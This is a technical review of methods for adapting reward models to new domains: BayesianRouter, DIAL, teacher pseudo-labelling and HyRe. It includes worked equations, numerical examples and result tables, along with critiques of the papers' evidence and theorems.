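BayesianRouter, which Wu and Lu released in October 2025, chooses a reward model for each pair of responses. It learns offline from pairs with known labels, then keeps learning online while the assistant trains.

The router needs a description of each pair. A 135-million-parameter language model reads the prompt x with each response and produces two vectors, which a small network combines into one vector h:

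$$e=\text{Enc}(x,y),\quad e'=\text{Enc}(x,y'),\qquad h=\text{MLP}\big([\,e+e';\ |e-e'|\,]\big)$$

The vector h describes the kind of comparison and does not change when the two responses are swapped. LASER's router uses only the prompt, but a reward model's mistakes also depend on the responses, for example on how much they differ.

For the offline stage, Wu and Lu ran every reward model on 50,402 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench and recorded which models picked the right response. Each reward model n gets a learned vector Eₙ, and its score on a pair is h·Eₙ. Whenever model n was right and model m was wrong, training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the models instead of to the responses:

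$$-\log\sigma\big(h\cdot E_n-h\cdot E_m\big)$$

This loss does not use pairs on which all the models were right or all were wrong. A second output layer uses those pairs too, by predicting separately whether each model will be right. Its loss has a weight of 0.2, and the online stage does not use this layer.

Online, the router models the reward r for choosing model n as a linear function of h plus noise, r = wₙ·h + ε. The weights wₙ are unknown, so the router keeps a Gaussian distribution over them, with mean μₙ and covariance Σₙ. It chooses by Thompson sampling, drawing one random set of weights from each model's distribution and selecting the model with the highest wₙ·h. A model with a slightly lower mean but an uncertain estimate will sometimes have the highest sampled value, so the router keeps trying it. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization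 of LLMs* (2025) explains that Thompson sampling explores where more information might change the choice and avoids options that are clearly worse.

After the assistant trains on a batch, the router updates each model's distribution using only the pairs that the model labelled:

$$\Sigma_n'=\Big(\Sigma_n^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i h_ih_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

$$\mu_n'=\Sigma_n'\Big(\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i r_ih_i\Big)$$

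Here σ² is the noise variance, which Wu and Lu set to 1. The router again computes its reward r from the negative training loss. It subtracts each pair's loss from the batch average, then rescales the result so that the 20th percentile of past values becomes 0 and the 80th becomes 1.

Both stages score a model by multiplying h by a vector of weights, so BayesianRouter sets each starting mean μₙ to the offline vector Eₙ.

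### One choice and one update

Suppose the pool has two reward models, A and B, and h is a single number instead of a long vector. Offline training gave A a mean weight of 0.40 and B a mean weight of 0.30. Both weights have a variance of 0.02, the value Wu and Lu use after offline training. A new pair arrives with h = 2.

1. The expected payouts are 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, but the router draws random weights before choosing. It draws 0.35 for A and 0.42 for B, which gives 0.70 and 0.84, so it chooses B. With these distributions, B wins the draw 31% of the time.
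2. B labels the pair and the assistant trains on it. The loss is 0.66 and the batch average is 0.62, a difference of −0.04. If the past percentiles are −0.08 and 0.12, the payout is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2.
3. B's variance becomes 1/(50 + 4) = 0.0185, and its mean becomes (50 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.2)/54 = 0.285. A's distribution does not change.

The next time a similar pair arrives, the router has a 28% chance of selecting B. The low payout moved B's expected payout only from 0.60 to 0.57, 7% of the way to the observed 0.2. Without offline training, Wu and Lu start the router from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the same observation would have moved the estimate 80% of the way to 0.2. The small variance keeps a few noisy payouts from overriding what the router learned from labelled pairs.

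Combining the offline and online stages can create a mismatch in scale. The offline stage uses a Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the differences between scores, so a reward model could start the online stage with an expected payout of 5. Online payouts always lie between 0 and 1, so that model's expected payout would fall whenever the router chose it, even if every payout were 1. Wu and Lu tested an alternative that puts separate offline and online scores on a common scale before blending them. They describe no such correction for BayesianRouter, though it outperformed the blend by 63.2 to 61.1 on AlpacaEval-2 and by 75.7 to 74.4 on GSM8K.

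### Results with four reward models

Wu and Lu used online DPO to train an assistant based on Llama 3. The fourth reward model in their pool was an older one built on Mistral. The first three columns below give the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one, as judged by GPT-4, and the last two give accuracy.

| Labels from | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
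| No preference training | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 67.63 | 54.29 |
| Mistral reward model | 56.02 | 52.50 | 59.60 | 72.78 | 56.00 |
| GRM-Llama3.2 | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.22 | 57.03 |
| GRM-gemma2 | 59.50 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 73.92 | 56.57 |
| Skywork 0.6B | 60.37 | 52.50 | 62.00 | 74.53 | 56.28 |
| Random choice | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
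| LASER | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| BayesianRouter, online stage only | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| BayesianRouter, both stages | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

BayesianRouter comes first on all five tests, but its lead over the best single model is small. On AlpacaEval-2 the lead is 1.4 points, or about 11 of 805 prompts, and the standard error of one such win rate is about 1.7 points. The lead is 15 of 1,319 problems on GSM8K and two of 80 prompts on MT-Bench. Wu and Lu give no error bars for these comparisons. Winning all five tests is more persuasive than winning any one, but the tests are not independent, because the three win rates all come from the same trained assistant.

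The competing methods also look weaker here than in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. LASER and majority vote do worse than the best single model on every test. GRM-Llama3.2 is the best single model on four tests and is close behind on GSM8K, so a developer who happened to choose it would have lost little. Used alone, the online stage never beats the best single model, and the offline stage beats it only on MT-Bench and GSM8K.

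### The cost of routing against ensembles

A router calls one reward model per pair, however many are in the pool. BayesianRouter also encodes the pair with its small language model and updates the Gaussian distributions, and neither step depends on the size of the reward models. Wu and Lu timed it on GSM8K with eight reward models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. It was much faster than majority vote and faster than using the slowest model alone, but slower than using the fastest alone. LASER was slightly faster than BayesianRouter because it reuses the assistant's own representations.

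Routing saves less memory than computation. In the timing test, the eight reward models occupied seven of the eight GPUs because the router might call any of them. A developer who uses one reward model could use most of those GPUs for training.

Xu et al. (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, spend a limited budget differently. They use a fast reward model for most pairs and send only the uncertain ones to a strong, expensive judge, which did much better than sending the same number of pairs at random. The best choice can change with the domain, since *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that the accuracy gained and the computation added by a judge's written reasoning vary between benchmarks. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) compared several methods for prompted judges on RewardBench 2. Routing between models improved on the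 baseline, but adding written criteria and combining repeated judgments gave higher accuracy for the same money or less. Prompted judges differ from the small scalar models in Wu and Lu's pool, but written criteria are easier to carry into a new field than a trained router.

### The router has a domain too

A developer adapting to a new domain needs the router to pick the reward model that will rank each pair correctly there. But the router was trained on HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, so it may choose poorly in an unfamiliar domain. Wu and Lu tested the offline stage on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and on RewardBench 2, which was not in its training data.

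| | HelpSteer3 | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | RewardBench 2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 77.54 | 75.44 | 59.22 | 78.76 | 85.10 | 75.61 | 77.61 |
| GRM-Llama3.2 | 81.43 | 84.33 | 68.44 | 81.18 | 96.00 | 95.73 | 87.65 |
| GRM-gemma2 | 79.51 | 80.04 | 67.38 | 79.03 | 97.60 | 90.85 | 85.88 |
| Skywork 0.6B | 81.14 | 77.64 | 70.92 | 90.05 | 92.70 | 92.38 | 85.34 |
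| Random choice | 79.80 | 79.94 | 65.96 | 82.80 | 92.80 | 87.80 | 84.48 |
| Majority vote | 83.17 | 77.74 | 67.73 | 85.75 | 96.50 | 90.85 | 85.64 |
| Offline router | 90.31 | 84.85 | 65.60 | 86.83 | 96.20 | 92.07 | 87.92 |

On HelpSteer3, the router beats the best single model by 8.9 points. On RewardBench 2, its lead shrinks to 0.3 points, or eight of 2,939 pairs. It leads only in factuality. It trails the Skywork model by 3.2 points in mathematics and by 5.3 in precise instructions, where it does no better than random choice.

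Before testing, Wu and Lu split each RewardBench 2 item into pairs, dropped the ties section, and removed every pair that all four reward models ranked wrongly. They filtered HelpSteer3 the same way. The filter raises every accuracy in the table and puts the oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks a correct model when there is one, at 100%. As *The Routing Plateau* (2026) notes for routers between language models, the oracle's accuracy depends only on the questions and the pool. Without the filter, this upper limit on any router's accuracy would be lower, and it could be far lower in a field that none of the models can judge.

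The filter makes it easy to see how much of the possible gain the router achieves. The router closes 48% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle on HelpSteer3, and 2% on RewardBench 2.

Besides applying the filter, Wu and Lu presumably left out some pairs for a reason they do not give. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* used 1,753 items from the same five domains, which would make more than 5,200 pairs. If the filter alone had reduced these to the 2,939 that remain, the best single model would have ranked only about half of the original pairs correctly, no better than chance.

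A much simpler rule, using the best single model for each domain, would have done better than the router on this test. The percentages imply that the test has 957 pairs in factuality, 282 in precise instructions, 372 in mathematics, 1,000 in safety and 328 in focus, so the rule would get 2,632 pairs right, or 89.6%, which is 48 more than the router. This result relies on picking the best models after seeing their test scores, but it suggests that a developer who can collect a few hundred labelled pairs in the target domain should first use them to find the best single model there.

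A more powerful router is unlikely to solve the problem. Replacing the encoder with one almost four times as large raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.92% to 88.06%. With the encoder frozen, a nonlinear output layer scored 88.42% and a linear one 88.35%. Wu and Lu suspect that the offline data are too few or too narrow. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) reports similar trouble with a router that chose between small judging programs and a language model. The router's first version barely beat random selection, so the developers enlarged the training set to 78,930 examples.

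### Correct labels or agreement with the assistant

The online stage is supposed to make up for poor transfer by learning from the pairs that the assistant produces. But it scores reward models using only the assistant's training loss, without any human feedback. Suppose training has made the assistant favour response A over response B, by a difference of 1 between their log-probability ratios. With β = 1, the DPO loss is 0.31 if the reward model labels A as better and 1.31 if it labels B as better. A lower loss gives a higher score, so the reward model whose label matches the assistant's preference gets the higher score, whichever response is correct. At the start, when the assistant is still identical to the reference copy, the loss is 0.69 for either label and doesn't help the router choose.

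Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low DPO loss means the reward model's rankings were informative and consistent. They also show that an untrained assistant tends to give slightly higher probability to the better response in a pair. But that tendency cancels out of the DPO loss, which measures only how far the assistant has moved from its reference copy. When they replaced the loss with a reward based on correct final answers, average accuracy fell to 73.9%, below random selection. If the loss worked because it detected correct labels, a reward based on the true answers should have worked at least as well. That reward may have given too little information, though, since it is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong.

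In the version published at ICLR 2026, Wu and Lu concede that the router's reward signal might favour reward models that agree with a flawed assistant. They argue that because the router keeps exploring, other reward models will change the assistant's behaviour, and the loss of a model that merely agreed with it will then rise. They also argue that good reward models are more consistent and so produce lower losses over time. Both defences seem weak against a systematic error. For example, a reward model that always prefers the longer response is consistent, and an assistant can easily learn that preference.

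Wu and Lu's replay experiment gives better evidence. They trained the assistant on the 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, whose correct labels they knew, instead of having it write responses. The router chose a reward model to label each pair without access to the correct label, so they could count how often the chosen model's label was right.

| Labels from | Correct labels | AlpacaEval-2 |
|---|---|---|
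| Random choice | 84.48 | 53.55 |
| LASER | 85.54 | 55.20 |
| Majority vote | 85.64 | 55.66 |
| GRM-Llama3.2 | 87.65 | 56.14 |
| Online stage only | 85.68 | 55.78 |
| Online stage only, comparing all four models' losses | 87.72 | 56.50 |
| Offline stage only | 87.92 | 56.72 |
| BayesianRouter | 88.23 | 57.63 |

The online stage alone labels about 35 more pairs correctly than random choice, but always using GRM-Llama3.2 would be better. Adding it to the offline stage gives nine more correct labels. The training loss therefore seems to carry some information about correctness, though not much in a run of only about 46 batches.

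The more revealing variant compares all four losses. It gives the chosen model a score of 1 if its loss is no higher than the pool's average and 0 otherwise, which removes the effect of some pairs being harder than others. For any one pair, the loss depends only on which response the label favours, so when the reward models disagree, the score is 1 exactly when the chosen model prefers the response the assistant currently leans towards. Although this score measures only agreement, using it still raised label accuracy to 87.7%. It does require calling every model.

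Agreement probably worked because most of the labels the assistant had trained on were correct, so its preferences were usually correct too. That may not be true in a new domain. Suppose three of the four reward models prefer a short, confident answer to the tenant's question about a deposit, and only the fourth prefers the better answer, which asks about jurisdiction. The assistant learns mostly from the three, so its loss is higher on labels from the fourth, and the router chooses the fourth less and less often. The offline stage could keep the router choosing the fourth, but only if the labelled pairs used to train the router included enough cases like this one.

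## DIAL: using unlabelled text from the new domain

Choosing among existing reward models doesn't help when none of them is accurate in the new domain. Many expert fields have plenty of text that nobody has labelled with preferences, such as a law firm's old letters. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposed DIAL, a way to use such text alongside labelled pairs from another domain.

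DIAL trains a reward model on the source pairs as usual, while also adjusting the network so that its internal representations of source and target text are hard to tell apart. If good English answers and good Korean answers have similar representations, a ranking learned in English should carry over to Korean. The method is meant to handle unfamiliar text, not missing knowledge or different standards.

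### Two heads on one network

The language model turns a prompt and response into an embedding, which is a list of 2,048 numbers in Wu and Choudhury's experiments. A linear reward head turns the embedding into a score. A second, slightly larger head, called the critic, turns the same embedding into another number. DIAL uses the critic's output during training to estimate how far apart the two domains' embeddings are.

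DIAL measures the distance between the source and target embeddings with the Wasserstein distance. If each domain's embeddings were a pile of sand, this would be the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. Suppose the embeddings have one dimension, with source texts at 0 and 1 and target texts at 3 and 4. The source texts have to move by 3 on average, so the distance is 3.

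Finding the cheapest way to move thousands of points is slow, so DIAL uses an equivalent definition, the dual form:

$$W(S,T)=\max_{d}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim S}[d(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim T}[d(z)]\big)$$

Here z is an embedding and d is any function whose slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. In the example, d(z) = −z averages −0.5 on the source and −3.5 on the target, which gives the same distance of 3. The slope limit is needed because d(z) = −100z would otherwise give 300.

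DIAL trains the critic to act as d and discourages steep slopes with a gradient penalty, (‖∇d‖ − 1)², at the embeddings and at random points between them. The penalty does not enforce the slope limit exactly. With DIAL's penalty weight of 1, the best straight-line critic in this example has a slope of 2.5 and estimates the distance as 7.5. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that DIAL builds on and used a weight of 10, which would give an estimate of 3.45. The critic can still indicate which way the network should move the embeddings, but its output is an unreliable measure of the distance.

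Training repeats four steps:

1. DIAL draws a small batch, usually four labelled source examples and four unlabelled target examples.
2. It freezes the language model and trains the critic to widen the gap between its average outputs for the two domains.
3. It freezes the critic and adjusts the language model's LoRA adapter to narrow that gap.
4. It trains the adapter and the reward head on the source pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

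Researchers call this adversarial domain adaptation because the second and third steps work against each other. Earlier versions used a classifier that guesses each text's domain instead of a critic. Shen and colleagues point out that when the classifier separates the domains perfectly, it provides almost no gradient, while the Wasserstein distance still does. They tested their critic on Amazon reviews, training on one type of product and predicting sentiment for another. Average accuracy was 77.8% without adaptation, 80.7% with a domain classifier and 82.4% with their critic.

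### What the error bound leaves out

Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with a theorem. They define a reward model's error ε as the average of σ(r(loser) − r(winner)) over a domain's pairs, and they bound the target error as follows:

$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+2KLW,\qquad L=\tfrac14$$

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' prompts and responses, K is the most the score can change per unit of distance, and L is the steepest slope of the sigmoid.

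Suppose the source error is 0.15, K is 2 and W is 0.2. The target error is then at most 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. Each misranked pair contributes at least 0.5 to the total, so up to 70% of the pairs could still be misranked. Reducing W to 0.05 lowers the limit to 0.20, which allows at most 40% to be misranked. If W is 1, the limit is 1.15, which rules nothing out because the error can't exceed 1. Wu and Choudhury give no estimates of K or W, so it is unclear whether the bound guarantees anything for their models.

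The theorem also assumes that one true reward function holds in both domains. Suppose chat annotators and solicitors compare the same answers to the tenant's question about a deposit. The texts are identical, so W is 0, and the bound says the target error is no higher than the source error. But if the solicitors reverse every label, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.9. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound for classifiers with a term for this kind of disagreement:

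$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+d(S,T)+\min\big(\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\big)$$

In this version, ε is the share of wrong answers, d is another measure of distance, and f_S and f_T give the correct labels in the source and target domains. If chat annotators and solicitors disagree on 20% of the pairs in each domain, the last term is 0.2, and unlabelled text cannot reduce it.

The bound can fail even when one true reward function covers both domains. Suppose the source prompts ask whether a landlord may keep a deposit in a country where the answer is yes, and the target prompts ask about a country where the answer is no. The prompts name the country, so one reward function can be right about both. They differ by a single word, so say the distance W is 0.1, and let K be 2 again. If the reward model scores "yes" 2 points above "no" for the first country, its source error is 0.12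 and the bound limits its target error to 0.22. But changing the country can change each score by at most 0.2, so "yes" still leads by at least 1.6 for the second country, and the true target error is at least 0.83.

The theorem is therefore false as stated. Its proof does not cover the case where the winner and loser swap between two nearly identical prompts. Shen and colleagues' bound for classifiers avoids this problem by adding the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve across both domains. In the deposit example, a term of this kind would be about 0.9 for any reward model with K = 2, a correct sign that transfer will fail.

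DIAL also reduces a different distance from the one in the theorem. The theorem's W is the distance between the two domains' prompts and responses themselves, which training cannot change, while DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings. One could restate the bound for embeddings, with K as the steepness of the reward head. But if training made every embedding ten times smaller, W would fall tenfold, and the reward head could restore the old scores with weights ten times larger, leaving KW and all the rankings unchanged. A fall in the critic's distance is therefore weak evidence of better transfer.

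### Four experiments with Gemma-2b

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, with three random seeds. They compared it with a reward model trained only on source labels and with two versions of that model, one that also learns to reproduce the preferred source responses and one that also learns to predict the next token of target text. Models trained on target labels show what labelled data would have achieved. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give correlations with human marks.

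| | Translated questions | Noisy posts | Safety | Essays, Pearson | Essays, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted base model | 56.1 | 55.3 | 62.9 | 0.408 | 0.394 |
| Source labels | 62.1 | 67.1 | 84.5 | 0.516 | 0.508 |
| Source labels, reproducing preferred responses | 60.9 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 0.567 | 0.562 |
| Source labels, predicting target text | 61.7 | 64.7 | 73.3 | 0.567 | 0.558 |
| DIAL | 66.1 | 70.3 | 92.0 | 0.577 | 0.556 |
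| Target labels | 65.9 | 72.7 | 99.9 | 0.857 | 0.855 |
| Source and target labels | 67.9 | 73.3 | – | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The first experiment used Reddit answers to legal questions, science questions and requests for simple explanations. The labelled source was the English text, and the targets were machine translations of it into Korean, Thai and Chinese. DIAL beat the model trained only on source labels in eight of the nine combinations of topic and language, and on average it matched the model trained on target labels. In the second experiment, the source was a formal English version of the posts, written by a larger Gemma model, and the target was the original posts. Here DIAL closed a little over half of the gap between the model trained only on source labels and the model trained on target labels.

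Training on the same target text with next-token prediction did not improve accuracy in either experiment, so DIAL's gains probably came from the alignment rather than from exposure to the text. But both experiments suit DIAL unusually well. Translation and rewriting change the wording but not the label, so the same true reward function applies in both domains almost by construction. The unlabelled target texts also appear to be versions of the labelled source texts, which would give nearly every source answer an exact counterpart to align with. A developer adapting a reward model from chat to law would have neither advantage.

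The safety experiment used ten labelled pairs from CValues, a Chinese dataset translated into English, as the source and 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset as the target. DIAL raised average accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, but the gain depended on which ten pairs had labels. Accuracy rose by about 10 points with two of the three sets, but only from 82.0% to 85.2% with the third, with a standard error of 4.2 points.

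A model trained on all the CValues labels ranks 99.9% of the pairs correctly, so safe and unsafe answers must form two clearly separate groups. Unlabelled text can reveal those groups, and the ten labels are needed only to identify which one is safe. Two competent legal opinions may not differ so clearly, in which case ten labels would help much less.

The essay experiment is closest to a real change of domain. The source was marked fragments of student essays, about 10 to 100 words long, and the target was whole essays of about 200 to 600 words. DIAL reached a Pearson correlation of 0.577 with the human marks, compared with 0.857 for a model trained on target labels, and closed only 18% of the gap. It beat the two simpler baselines by 0.01, which is within the variation between seeds. Both baselines did slightly better than DIAL on Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the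 essays.

DIAL can also be hard to tune without target labels. Wu and Choudhury lowered the learning rate in one experiment and added weight decay in another to keep training stable. Zhao and colleagues found a related problem when they used a domain classifier to adapt models that recognise handwritten and photographed digits. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source training accuracy kept improving, so a developer with no target labels would not see the decline.

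Wu and Choudhury also tried DIAL during reinforcement learning, where the assistant's responses gradually move away from those in the reward model's training data. After each pass through 227 prompts that test when to refuse, they treated the assistant's latest responses as the new target domain and adapted the reward model to them. The assistant improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The test was small. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a test of DIAL.

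### Aligning the wrong feature

Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL can align the domains through a shortcut. They illustrate this with a task in which the model must pick the odd one out from a list of foods. A model trained on lists with four desserts and one other food tended to learn "not a dessert," which is useless for a list of sauces. Across 20 combinations of food categories, DIAL raised average accuracy from 31.8% to 55.9%, where chance is 20%.

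The shortcut appears if the source lists contain fruit with one vegetable and the target lists contain vegetables with one fruit. Take one right and one wrong answer from each domain, and suppose the network can represent two features:

| | Vegetable | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| Source, right answer: carrot among fruit | 1 | 1 |
| Source, wrong answer: apple among fruit | 0 | 0 |
| Target, right answer: apple among vegetables | 0 | 1 |
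| Target, wrong answer: carrot among vegetables | 1 | 0 |

If the embedding keeps only the "odd one out" feature, each domain has one answer at 1 and one at 0. The Wasserstein distance between the domains is 0, and a reward head that scores 1 above 0 ranks both domains correctly. If the embedding keeps only the "vegetable" feature, the distance is also 0 and the source ranking is still correct, but the target ranking is completely wrong. Both of DIAL's losses are the same in the two cases, so training does not favour the useful feature. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data, since lists from many categories would be harder to align by the type of food alone.

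Zhao and colleagues proved that good alignment can even destroy a rule that worked in both domains. In their example, the source is numbers between −1 and 0, the target is numbers between 1 and 2, and a number is labelled positive if it lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Adding 1 to the source numbers and subtracting 1 from the target numbers aligns them perfectly between 0 and 1. But the numbers labelled positive are now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. The source and target error rates of any rule that uses the aligned numbers therefore add up to 100%, so a rule that is perfect on the source gets every target number wrong. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives another example in which adversarial alignment does worse than guessing, although ordinary source training would have transferred. A developer could not detect this failure from the training losses, and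 *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that the error added by alignment may be unobservable.

The choice of unlabelled text can cause the same kind of damage. Half of the responses in the source pairs are winners and half are losers, but a law firm's archive might contain almost only good letters. If DIAL aligned the two sets perfectly, and the reward head separated the source winners from the losers, half of the letters would be scored as losers. If 90% of the letters were good, at least 40% of the archive would be good letters scored as losers.

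### Labels from a stronger model

A developer can also have a model label the unlabelled text instead of aligning it with the source, which is called pseudo-labelling. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes the classical version, in which a model trained on labelled data predicts labels for unlabelled examples and then trains on both. The risk is that some of the predicted labels are wrong and the model trains on them anyway. *ConsistRM* (2026) tries to limit this in a generative reward model by comparing the model's verdicts across repeated samples and training iterations, and giving a neutral label to pairs whose verdicts are inconsistent.

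Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used a stronger model in a different way. They used Llama-3.3-70B as the teacher to generate three new responses for each target prompt. They paired each new response with the original one from the dataset and always labelled the new one as preferred, without having the teacher compare them.

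They trained assistants based on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using supervised fine-tuning and five preference-training methods. In the three tests, the domain changed from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing requests about violence. The first two columns below show how often GPT-5 nano preferred the Llama assistant's response to a human one in the target domain. The last column gives the diversity of 16 summaries of the same article, measured as one minus their average similarity.

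| Training of the assistant | News summaries | Cooking answers | Diversity of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on source responses | 36.1 | 60.1 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuning on human target responses | 54.9 | 64.9 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's target responses | 83.4 | 76.0 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO on source data | 58.1 | 61.5 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO on pseudo-labelled target data | 78.5 | 75.5 | 0.07 |

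Pseudo-labelling produced the largest gains, and a control run suggests that most of them came from the target domain's text. When the teacher wrote responses to source prompts instead, DPO raised the win rate on news only from 58.1% to 62.9%. Giving the same teacher target prompts added another 15.6 points. A tenth of the synthetic data worked almost as well as all of it.

The adapted assistant's summaries became less varied. About 10% followed a template that began "The article discusses," close to the teacher's rate of 10.5%, compared with 0.2% of human summaries. Reinforcement learning preserved more variety, with diversity scores of 0.22 to 0.25. Some uniformity may be acceptable in news summaries, but it also makes the win rates harder to interpret. The judge is a language model, so part of the gain could reflect a bias toward prose written by another language model. Karouzos and colleagues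 found that the judge agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, but they checked this only on the engineering and cooking questions, and the annotators were not required to have expertise in either subject.

These results all measure assistants rather than reward models. Karouzos and colleagues also trained reward models on the synthetic pairs for the reinforcement-learning runs, but they did not report how accurately those models ranked responses. The closest evidence is from the safety test, where 95.6% of the Llama assistant's responses to prompts about violence were safe with a reward model trained on pseudo-labelled pairs, compared with 39.5% with a source-trained reward model. But the first assistant had also been fine-tuned on the teacher's refusals before reinforcement learning. In the OLMo version, that fine-tuning alone made 95.6% of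 responses safe, and reinforcement learning added about 0.4 percentage points, so the reward model may have contributed very little.

Using such pairs to adapt a reward model would probably cause problems. One language model, the teacher, wrote every preferred response, and the rejected ones came from the original dataset, so a reward model could fit the pairs by learning to recognise the teacher's style. That would not help it choose between two responses from the same assistant. In law, the original responses might be letters by experienced solicitors, and this method would label them all as worse.

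## HyRe: reweighting an ensemble with a handful of labels

A law firm with no comparisons could still ask a solicitor to compare five or ten pairs of answers. That is too few to train a reward model, but it may be enough to choose among judgments a model already contains. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024 and since revised) describes a way to do this called HyRe. HyRe puts 100 small output layers, or heads, on one shared language model. Each head scores answers separately, and a few labelled pairs from the target domain determine how much each head counts.

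### A hundred heads on one network

Heads trained on the same pairs and the same network tend to give nearly the same scores, so choosing between them makes little difference. HyRe keeps the heads different by making each head's score the sum of the outputs of two parts, a random network that stays fixed and a part that learns.

Suppose that in one training pair, the random part of head 1 puts the better response 3 points ahead and the random part of head 2 puts it 1 point behind. If training brings both heads to a lead of 2 points, the learned parts must add −1 and +3. On unfamiliar text, the random parts might give leads of 4 and −5, which the learned parts were not trained to offset. If the learned parts still add −1 and +3, the heads give leads of 3 and −2 and disagree about which response is better.

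Lee and colleagues also tried penalizing similarity between heads during training. In their early experiments, this often made the heads diverse but inaccurate.

The heads need little extra compute or memory because they share most of their parameters. One network with 128 hidden units produces the random parts of all 100 heads, and another network produces the learned parts. Together the two networks have 550,000 parameters, or 0.03% of a 2-billion-parameter model, and they add less than 1% to the time and memory needed for scoring. Lee and colleagues attached the heads to published reward models and trained the combined models on UltraFeedback. Adapting to a new domain changes only the 100 weights on the heads, so a developer can store one set of weights per domain and switch between them.

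### From errors to weights

HyRe runs every head on the adaptation set, the few labelled pairs from the target domain, and counts how many pairs each head ranks wrongly. If head k makes L errors, its weight w and the final score r are

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},\qquad r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

Take three heads that make 1, 2 and 4 errors. The exponentials of the negative error counts are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. For a new pair of responses, A and B, suppose the heads' scores for A minus their scores for B are 1, −0.5 and −3. The average difference is −0.83 with equal weights and 0.47 with the new weights, so reweighting moves A ahead of B.

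This reweighting is a form of generalized Bayesian updating, which Bissiri, Holmes and Walker set out in 2016. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the observed data. The general version multiplies it by e to the power of minus the loss, for any loss the user chooses. Here the loss is the number of errors, so each error divides a head's weight by e, or about 2.7. Ordinary updating would give the same weights if we assumed that the best head agrees with each label only 73% of the time, because 0.27/0.73 is about 1/e. HyRe therefore treats the labels as fairly noisy, and a single error does not eliminate a good head.

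The Bradley-Terry loss, a form of cross-entropy, would be the more obvious choice, but it has no upper limit. Suppose head A ranks nine of ten pairs correctly by 5 points each and gets the tenth wrong by 8 points. Its total loss is 8.06, almost all of it from one pair. Head B, which is close to guessing, ranks six pairs correctly and four wrongly, all by 0.1 points, for a total loss of 6.84. Weights based on this loss give head B 77% of the total, whereas weights based on error counts give head A 95%.

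With ten labels, counting errors did better than cross-entropy on all three RewardBench subsets that Lee and colleagues tested. On Do Not Answer, which contains questions that a responsible model should refuse, it reached 71.3%, compared with 62.3% for cross-entropy and 58.6% for equal weights. With only one label, cross-entropy was ahead on two of the three subsets, probably because the size of a head's lead carries information that an error count discards. But cross-entropy hardly improved after the first label.

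Lee and colleagues also varied how sharply the weights respond to errors. When they put nearly all the weight on the best head, accuracy on a set of RewardBench subsets was 92.9% with either one label or twenty. With the standard formula, accuracy rose from 92.7% with one label to 93.7% with twenty, because the formula keeps many heads in use. After twenty labels, its weights were on average as spread out as equal weights on 43 heads.

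### RewardBench and the number of labels

The paper claims that, with one to five labels per distribution, HyRe outperforms the best 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench. The 2B model is GRM-Gemma2 and the 8B model is an older Skywork model. The table gives the paper's overall scores beside the plain average of the four section scores, which is RewardBench's usual overall score when the older test sets are excluded.

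| | 2B, paper's overall score | 2B, average of sections | 8B, paper's overall score | 8B, average of sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 88.4 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
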